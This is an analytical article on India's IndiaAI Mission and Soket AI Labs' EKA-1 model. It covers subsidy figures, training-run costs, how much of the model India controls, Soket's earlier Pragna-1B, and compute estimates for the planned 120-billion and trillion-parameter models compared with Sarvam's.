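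Published figures differ on how much of a model builder's computing costs the state pays. An unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* put it at 100%, compared with 40% for other users. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* attributes the same quotation to the news site Moneycontrol, so the two articles count as one source. In February 2026, the government's press office, PIB, said the state supports "up to 25% of compute costs" through grants and equity.

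Sarvam's award is a partial check on the 25% limit. Outlook Business reports a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore for a project costing ₹246.71 crore, or 40%. But PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the state's financial and computing support at ₹246.72 crore, nearly the whole cost. The government may have raised its share from 40% to 100%, or 40% may have been a grant and the rest provided in exchange for equity, but neither explanation fits a 25% limit.

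### Soket's $27 million

The investors in Soket's seed round were the IndiaAI Mission, Bajaj Finance, Pennant Technologies, Finvolve and India Accelerator, according to Business Standard, which does not say how much each put in. 中财网 reports a split of about $21 million in computing and storage from the government and $6 million from private investors.

中财网 names no source for these figures. It published them nearly eight hours before Business Standard's article, so they came from somewhere else, possibly an interview with a founder. Until an earlier report or Soket confirms them, the 中财网 item is the only evidence for them.

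The private figure is plausible. Bajaj and Pennant together invested about $4 million, which leaves about $2 million for the two smaller investors. 中财网 also reports that Soket received access to 1,536 H100 chips, more than the 896 used in its final training run.

The lead investor in a seed round normally receives shares in return, but neither Business Standard nor 中财网 reports whether the Mission did. As a shareholder, the government might get a vote if a foreign company offered to buy Soket. If it only gave computing credits, it would have to rely on its contract or India's investment rules to influence the sale.

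Sarvam received more from both the state and private investors:

| | Soket | Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | About $21 million | ₹246.72 crore, about $28 million |
| H100 chips | 1,536 | 4,096 |
| Private investment | About $6 million in the seed round | $234 million in a June 2026 round |

*India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round* (Krishnadevan, 2026) gives the figure for Sarvam's private funding. Soket's public support is about three quarters of Sarvam's, but its private funding is less than 3% of Sarvam's. Sarvam could therefore survive far more easily without government support.

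Both awards are much smaller than the one to BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. BharatGen received ₹988 crore ($112 million), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. That is about half of the innovation centre's original budget, although some of the support may come from the Mission's separate computing budget.

### What the final run cost

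The average subsidised rate of ₹65 covers many types of chip, including cheaper ones than Soket used. For an H100, Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* gives a subsidised price of ₹92 an hour in mid-2025. At that rate, Soket's final run of about 794,000 GPU-hours comes to:

794,000 × ₹92 ≈ ₹73 million, or ₹7.3 crore

The BharatGen figures imply about 88 rupees to the dollar, which makes this roughly $830,000. The ministry's own comparison, as Inc42 reported it, puts the price elsewhere in the world at $2.30 to $3 an hour:

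| Price used | Per GPU-hour | Final run |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised H100 | ₹92, or $1.04 | $0.8 million |
| The same H100 before a 40% subsidy | ₹153, or $1.74 | $1.4 million |
| Commercial rate abroad | $2.30–3.00 | $1.8–2.4 million |

The subsidised price is between a third and a half of the commercial one. The subsidy explains only part of that gap, since the Indian price was already lower before the subsidy. These are 2025 prices, and the middle row assumes that the ₹92 includes the usual 40% subsidy. If the government paid for all of Soket's computing for the run, the table shows how much that support was worth.

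The final run also used only a small part of the award. At $1.74 an hour, $21 million would buy about 12 million GPU-hours, enough to run 1,536 chips for nearly 11 months. The run used less than 7% of that. Storage, failed experiments, data filtering and fine-tuning take some of the rest, but most of the award could still be available for reinforcement learning and the larger model that the Mission chose Soket to build. Salaries are an additional cost. A headline such as "India trains a model for under $1 million" would therefore be misleading about the project, because that figure covers only the final run.

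### How Indian is EKA-1?

PIB describes Sarvam's platform as developed, deployed and governed "entirely in India", and officials use "sovereign" in much the same way for all the Mission's models. For EKA-1, the answer depends on the layer:

| Layer | Indian | Foreign | What outsiders could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | – | NVIDIA's design and Taiwanese manufacturing | New chips and spare parts |
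| Data centres | Sites, power and most operators | Much of the equipment, and some owners | Replacement equipment |
| Design | The combination and its tuning | Nearly all the components | Future research |
| Software | Soket's own code, including LOOP | NVIDIA's drivers, vLLM and SGLang | Updates and support |
| Training data | Selection, filtering and many Indian texts | Much of the web text and code, perhaps also the source of the synthetic data | Future access to data or to the model that writes it |
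| Weights | Soket's training | – | Nothing, once someone has a copy |
| Staff | Founders at Indian institutions | – | Nothing, though foreign companies can hire them |
| Licence | Soket's grant of rights | A standard American text | Nothing |

**Chips** are the layer India controls least. The suppliers that Analytics India Magazine lists for the Mission offer processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, all American companies. NVIDIA wants to keep selling, and Puri's *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA* presents the company as a partner in the Mission. But the US government can restrict its exports. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped imports of advanced chips by most countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

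A new rule of that kind would limit the next training run, especially for a much larger model, but it would not stop the chips already in Indian data centres. India's factories can't yet make up the shortfall. Tata Electronics is building a ₹91,526 crore plant in Gujarat, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*, but the plant is meant for 28-nanometre and older processes, which are several generations behind the one used for the H100.

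**Data centres** are more firmly under Indian control. Most of the Mission's suppliers are Indian companies, such as Yotta and Tata Communications, although Netmagic belongs to NTT of Japan. Soket's introduction to its technical report does not name the operator of its 896-chip cluster. Any data centre in India is subject to Indian courts and would be hard for a foreign government to shut down directly.

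EKA-1's design depends on American and Chinese research, but the published ideas cannot be withdrawn. Patents could still restrict their use, because the patent grant in Apache 2.0 would not cover a patent that NVIDIA or DeepSeek held on one of the components. There is no sign of a patent dispute.

The software tools vLLM and SGLang are open source, so an Indian team could maintain its own copies. NVIDIA owns CUDA, which programs use to control its chips. If NVIDIA cut off access, installed versions would keep working but would not get security fixes or support for newer chips. Hugging Face is an American company and could block downloads from India. Users could still download the same weights from AIKosh if it hosts them, as Ahmed reported.

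The training data raises the most difficult question about Indian control, because Soket used synthetic text and its introduction does not name the model that generated it. If that model was foreign, EKA-1 could have picked up its opinions and errors as well as its style. For example, a Chinese model might describe the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh as Chinese territory, and EKA-1 could learn this claim unless Soket's filters removed it. There could also be a legal problem, since several large AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their output, though the terms of other models, including many with open weights, allow it. Soket could resolve these questions by publishing the name of each model it used and the share of the text each one generated.

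India's claim to sovereignty is strongest for the model's weights and licence. Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to anyone who keeps to its terms, so even Soket could not withdraw it from someone who already has a copy. Users in other countries get the same terms, which means India has secure access to EKA-1 but no exclusive use of it.

Indian control also depends on Soket keeping its staff. Upperwal's background is at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, and his co-founder Singh teaches at IIT Gandhinagar, according to Business Standard. Vaishnaw hopes that projects like theirs will bring Indian researchers home from abroad. But Soket reportedly has a team of only 20, so a foreign laboratory could remove much of its ability to improve the model by hiring four or five people.

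India can count on keeping EKA-1, so it is fair to call the model "sovereign". The word exaggerates India's control over a successor, which the country cannot count on being able to train.

### Does India need its own models?

**Continuity of access** became a much stronger argument after the US issued an order against Anthropic in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department's order applied to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. On 12 June, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department's letter.

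According to The Wire, India had only that month joined a small group of countries with access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so an Indian company could have switched to an older Claude model and waited, but it could not have known for how long. Anthropic has since put newer Fable models on general release. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls.

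An Indian company had lost a foreign service at short notice before. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other tools for Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned refiner, after the European Union sanctioned the company. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

Both cases involved services that ran on a supplier's own systems, so they support keeping model weights locally, wherever the model was developed, and support Indian models only indirectly. EKA-1 would also have been a poor replacement for Fable 5 on hard tasks, though it could have kept simpler work going.

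The second argument concerns **languages**. Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages* reported in February, without giving scores, that Indian models, including Soket's, had beaten leading international systems on some Indian-language tasks. In Soket's own later tests, three foreign models did better than EKA-1 on each of the two Indian-language benchmarks.

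The argument is stronger for languages with few paying customers. A company in California has little commercial reason to improve its model's Santali, but an Indian ministry can make that improvement a condition of the next payment. This is only a possibility for EKA-1, since the Mission has not published Soket's milestones.

The third argument is **control of data**. Pennant's founder, Rama Raju, said in Business Standard that regulated institutions need locally built models that they can run on their own infrastructure and govern under their own policies. Pennant has invested in Soket, so he is not a neutral source. A 2018 US law lets American courts demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad, so keeping data in Mumbai does not always protect it from foreign demands. A bank can avoid this risk by running any open-weight model on its own server. Whether the model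 was built locally matters only if the bank distrusts what a foreign developer may have put into the weights, or wants a supplier subject to Indian courts.

The main objection is cost. American AI start-ups raised $97 billion in 2024 and Indian ones $780.5 million, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. India spends 0.65% of its national income on research and development, compared with 3.5% in the United States. Krishnadevan called Sarvam's $234 million "a drop in the ocean" by the standards of leading laboratories. Analysts told Nukta (2026) that India was unlikely to have a breakthrough like DeepSeek's.

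These comparisons are a good reason to doubt that India can match the strongest models soon. They are a much weaker argument against EKA-1, which was never going to match those models. Soket's reported computing award is under 2% of the Mission's budget, and most of the rest pays for things that India might want anyway, such as cheap chips for universities.

A related worry is that people will have to put up with weaker models for the sake of national pride. This could happen if the government told its departments to buy Indian models regardless of test results, and citizens would then be harmed by errors such as a wrongly translated pension letter. Funding a model doesn't require anyone to use it, however, and a ministry can let each office choose what works best.

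The hardest objection to answer is that foreign open weights are free. India could store copies of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which beat EKA-1 on most of Soket's tests, in a government data centre for almost nothing. That would protect against losing access to the model just as well as training a new one would.

Upperwal rejected this sort of reasoning in 2024, when he told Analytics India Magazine that AI was about building sovereign technology and that his work with the government had shown him how necessary it was. He sells such technology, and an appeal to experience is a weak argument. A stronger one is that foreign companies may stop publishing their models. India could keep the models it had already downloaded, but it would get no new ones from those companies. A country with people who had already collected the data, run 896 chips for weeks and fixed what went wrong could continue from the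 last open model, while a country that had only downloaded models would first need time to learn. How much this matters depends on how likely foreign companies are to stop publishing, which nobody knows.

A team could also get much of that experience, for less money, by taking an existing foreign model and training it further on several hundred billion tokens of Indian text. The Mission's rules let applicants start from an open model if they could convince its experts, Outlook Business reported. The resulting model would still inherit whatever the original developer put in, and its tokenizer might handle Tamil badly. A fair test would give both approaches the same 794,000 GPU-hours and compare the results on MILU, but no such comparison seems to exist for EKA-1.

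## Soket's earlier models and its plans for larger ones

For Pragna-1B in 2024, Soket tried adapting a foreign model, which was cheaper than training from scratch. The approach worked poorly in Indian languages, so the company started again from random parameters. EKA-1's main training took about 125 times as much computation as Pragna-1B's, and the trillion-parameter model that Soket wants to build next could need about 20 times as much as EKA-1's.

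### From smart cities to Pragna-1B

Analytics India Magazine's *Soket AI Labs Becomes the First Indian Startup to Build Solutions* reports that Soket's first product, before its language models, was a decentralised data exchange for cities, and that Upperwal had studied high-performance computing and worked with the housing ministry on its Smart Cities project. The article names Upperwal as the only founder, while VCCircle's *Isomorph, Soket AI pocket early-stage funding* (2026) says he and Singh founded Soket together in 2019.

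The change came after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited India in June 2023. He told an audience in Delhi that a small team had no hope of competing with OpenAI at training foundation models but should try anyway. Upperwal set out to build artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities), beginning with small models. Soket got its computing power from start-up programmes run by NVIDIA and Amazon and from a government cluster in Pune.

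Soket launched Pragna-1B on 1 May 2024, according to Indian Startup News' *AI research firm Soket AI Labs partners with Google Cloud*. The team first tried to transfer TinyLlama's abilities from English to Hindi, Gujarati and Bangla. When the results were disappointing, they kept a similar design and trained new parameters. The whole effort took six months. Because text was scarce, Soket also built Bhasha-Wiki, a translation of 6.3 million Wikipedia articles into six languages.

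| | Pragna-1B | EKA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights released | May 2024 | December 2026 |
| Parameters | 1.25 billion, all active | 26.3 billion, about 3.6 billion active |
| Main training | 150 billion tokens | 6.5 trillion tokens |
| Longest text | 2,048 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Natural languages | 4 | 39 |
| Computing time | About 8,000 hours on A100 chips | About 794,000 hours on H100 chips |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0 | 92.0 |

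Pragna-1B was a weak model even for 2024. Soket AI Labs' model card, *Pragna-1b*, reports a score of 22% on a Hindi version of ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, so random guessing would score slightly higher. Its average over three Hindi tests matched that of Meta's Llama 2, which has more than five times as many parameters but was built mainly for English. Google's Gemma 7B scored nearly twice as much. In English, Pragna-1B scored slightly below TinyLlama.

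The card also includes samples of the model's writing, which are fluent but often false, and Soket deserves some credit for publishing them. In one English sample, Mao Zedong visits India in 1959 and Chinese soldiers assassinate him a year later.

Upperwal told Analytics India Magazine at the time that it was "absolutely critical" to keep all of Soket's generative models small, but about a year later he agreed to build one with nearly a hundred times as many parameters.

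### What Soket promised in 2025

The IndiaAI Mission selected Soket in May 2025 to build India's first open-source model with 120 billion parameters, suited to the country's many languages and aimed at defence, healthcare and education, Analytics India Magazine reported. Soket planned to launch a model with 7 billion parameters in six months and a first version of the large one in twelve, according to a June 2025 Inc42 article excerpted by QOSHE as *Inside India's High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT* (2025).

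That meant the small model was due by about the end of 2025 and the large one by mid-2026. Neither seems to have appeared. In December 2025, Project EKA was still calling the 120-billion-parameter model "upcoming" on AIKosh, and that page now links to only one Soket model, EKA-1.

Soket therefore delivered a model with 22% of the promised parameters, about 18 months after its selection. Defence is still among the intended users, but banking, cybersecurity and legal services have replaced healthcare and education. A move towards customers who can pay would be understandable for a company with few private investors, though the Mission may have been more interested in public services.

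EKA-1 may still have been a sensible step. Discovering a mistake in the optimizer or the data costs far less with a model of this size, and Soket had never trained a comparable model. EKA-1 was also more ambitious than the 7-billion-parameter model it apparently replaced. But it doesn't fulfil the 2025 commitment, and the government would have been clearer if it had said so in its November announcement.

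### What Soket showed at the February 2026 summit

News reports differ on whether Soket launched a model at the AI summit in New Delhi. Tech Observer counted four new Indian models, including one from "Socket", but did not give its name or size. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Summit 2026*, counted three, from Sarvam, Gnani.ai and BharatGen.

Three is almost certainly the right number. Soket's invitation to its 16 February session, *Inside India's Frontier Lab and Its Global South Impact*, promised only a "first preview" of Project EKA, along with a panel discussion and demonstrations of two other systems, DHRITH and SARTHI. DHRITH transcribes speech in Indian languages and is meant to detect emotion, while SARTHI is apparently a tool for agronomy. OpenForge (2026), a government project site, also lists the session, and Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* includes Soket among the companies with products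 on display.

Tech Observer probably counted the preview as a launch. It claimed that the new Indian models beat foreign ones on some Indian-language tasks, but this is poor evidence about Soket because outsiders had no Soket foundation model of this generation to test.

### Project EKA

Project EKA is a partnership between Soket and IIT Gandhinagar, which leads the academic side. According to its description on AIKosh, the project will provide a "transparent and inclusive foundation model stack", from datasets and benchmarks to training infrastructure, with later extensions to speech and images.

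So far the project has been more open with its models than with its data. At four bytes per token, the 458 GB collection it published in 2025 would contain about 115 billion tokens, under 1% of the 13 trillion that Soket gathered for EKA-1. The count would be lower for text in Indian scripts, where a token usually takes up more bytes. The page calls the collection "open source", but the licence listed there forbids commercial use, which open-source licences must allow.

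### How EKA-1 could help train a larger model

According to Business Standard, Soket is already using EKA-1 to train a much larger model for mathematics, code and advanced reasoning, though the article doesn't explain how.

EKA-1 could write training examples. Suppose it solves a certain kind of maths problem 30% of the time. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is:

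1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

A program checks the answers, and the larger model trains only on the correct solutions. EKA-1 needs about 7.2 billion operations to write a token, so generating 100 billion tokens of attempts would take about 0.5% of the computation used in its main training. The share of chip time would be higher, because chips work less efficiently when generating text. As in reinforcement learning, problems that EKA-1 never solves contribute nothing. The larger model would learn to reliably solve problems that EKA-1 solves only occasionally, but it would need another source of solutions to harder problems.

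It could also grade existing text, such as by marking which web pages contain careful reasoning. Reading all 13 trillion tokens would take about two thirds as much computation as EKA-1's main training, which is too much for a filter. Developers usually have a model like EKA-1 grade perhaps a million pages instead, then train a tiny classifier on those grades and use it to grade the rest.

A third use of EKA-1 is as a test bed for larger models. Soket can try a new data mixture or optimizer setting at EKA-1's size before using it in a larger model, and it can reuse the tokenizer. Soket could also start the larger model from EKA-1's parameters, copying each expert several times and letting the copies diverge during training.

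"Used to train" fits the first two better than the third, because a test bed informs the training but isn't part of it. I'd guess that writing examples is the most likely, since programs can check so many answers in mathematics and code, but Soket could be doing all three.

The plan reverses advice that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, gave Indian developers in 2024. QOSHE quotes him as wanting to leave the large models to Silicon Valley and use them to create data for small Indian ones. He had a point about quality, since six of the seven models that Soket compared with EKA-1 did better on both maths tests, and several would probably make better teacher models. EKA-1's advantages are that Soket controls it completely and that it writes long answers cheaply.

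### The reported dates

Only one report gives dates for the larger models. 中财网 wrote on 1 December that Soket plans to launch a 120-billion-parameter model in the first quarter of 2027 and attempt a trillion-parameter one in the second half of that year. It also reported that Soket was negotiating with investors for more than $200 million, over 30 times the private money in its seed round.

No earlier report with the same dates has been found. Ahmed published the same two model sizes five days later, possibly from the same original source, but he gives no dates and calls the trillion-parameter model a long-term goal. Business Standard also mentions trillion-parameter models but gives no date. The sizes are therefore fairly well supported, while the dates and the $200 million rest on a single short news item.

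The first date is feasible if training has already begun. Soket hasn't said how many of the 120 billion parameters will be active, but NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which is about that size, activates 12.7 billion. If Soket's model activates the same number and trains on 6.5 trillion tokens, as EKA-1 did, the main run would need about 3.5 times EKA-1's computation. At EKA-1's efficiency, that is 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about two and a half months on the 1,536 H100 chips that Soket can reportedly use. Training on 13 trillion tokens would take five months. If the "much larger model" that EKA-1 is helping to train is the 120-billion-parameter one, a release by the end of March is possible, though probably without finished reinforcement learning.

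### Could Soket train a trillion parameters?

The number of active parameters and the number of training tokens matter much more here than the total. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a useful model for the calculation, since it has about a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Relative to EKA-1's main training, that is:

(32 × 15.5) ÷ (3.6 × 6.5) ≈ 21 times the computation

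If each chip gets through as much work per hour as in the final run that Soket AI reports for EKA-1, the larger run needs:

794,000 × 21.2 ≈ 16.8 million GPU-hours

16.8 million ÷ 1,536 chips ≈ 10,960 hours, or 15 months

A run that began on 1 July 2027 would end in late September 2028. If EKA-1's 794,000 GPU-hours covered the 7.5 trillion tokens that Makhana Mornings and others reported in November, the ratio would fall to about 18 and the run would take 13 months, which doesn't change the conclusion.

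Efficiency could change it. The table shows the length of the run in months, from EKA-1's estimated rate up to DeepSeek-V3's:

| Operations per second on each chip | 1,536 chips | 3,072 chips | 4,096 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 trillion (EKA-1) | 15.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 98 trillion (twice EKA-1) | 7.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 196 trillion (four times EKA-1) | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 340 trillion (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

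Soket would have to use its present chips about two and a half times as efficiently to finish in the second half of 2027. That is plausible, because EKA-1's efficiency was so low and a larger model gives each chip larger matrices to multiply, which chips do more efficiently. But a trillion parameters and the optimizer's records would take up about 12 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 150 H100s before any text is processed. The chips would have to exchange far more data than they did for EKA-1, and waiting for that data could cancel much of the gain.

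Breakdowns would also delay training. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 1,536 chips would stop about every 33 hours.

Soket could instead choose a recipe that needs less compute and data. Training a trillion-parameter model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take six months on 1,536 chips, even at EKA-1's efficiency. Soket already has enough text for this, whereas Kimi K2's recipe needs 2.5 trillion more tokens than the company has collected, unless it repeats some. The model would probably be weaker than one trained with Kimi K2's full recipe.

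Money looks like less of an obstacle, provided Soket raises the $200 million. At the unsubsidised Indian price of about $1.74 per GPU-hour, the 15-month run would cost about $29 million. That is more than the Mission's entire reported award, but a small part of the $200 million. The rest would have to cover failed experiments, reinforcement learning and a team much larger than 20 people.

"Attempt" may also mean only that Soket will start the run in 2027, which it could readily do. Soket is unlikely to finish the model by December 2027, and if it did, the model would have taken as much computation to train as an open model that Moonshot released in mid-2025.

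### Sarvam is further along

Sarvam made nearly the same promise as Soket and came much closer to keeping it. In November 2025, its co-founder Vivek Raghavan told Business Standard that the company was trying to release its own 120-billion-parameter model by February. In February 2026, it presented Sarvam-105B and the smaller Sarvam-30B. The larger model handles texts of up to 128,000 tokens, about twice EKA-1's limit, according to Business Today (2026). If Soket's next model arrives on time, it will compete with an Indian model of similar size that has been out for a year.

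Sarvam also has more data, computing power and money. It trained Sarvam-30B on 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Kimi K2's total. At EKA-1's efficiency, the trillion-parameter run in the table would take 5.6 months on the 4,096 H100s that the Mission granted Sarvam. The company has raised $234 million from investors as the first part of a planned $300 million round, according to VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026).

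Sarvam is planning a trillion-parameter model as well. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam will build it from scratch in India and price it "five times cheaper" than global rivals, which presumably means a fifth of their price. According to an undated AskFuzz summary that cites Business Standard, the company has brought the date forward and now aims to finish within six months. The summary mentions the June funding round, so the deadline falls between mid-December 2026 and early June 2027, before Soket plans to begin.

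Sarvam could miss that date too, since a trillion-parameter model would be almost ten times the size of its largest release. But Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model in the month it had planned to release one with 120 billion, while Soket's 120-billion-parameter model is already about six months late.
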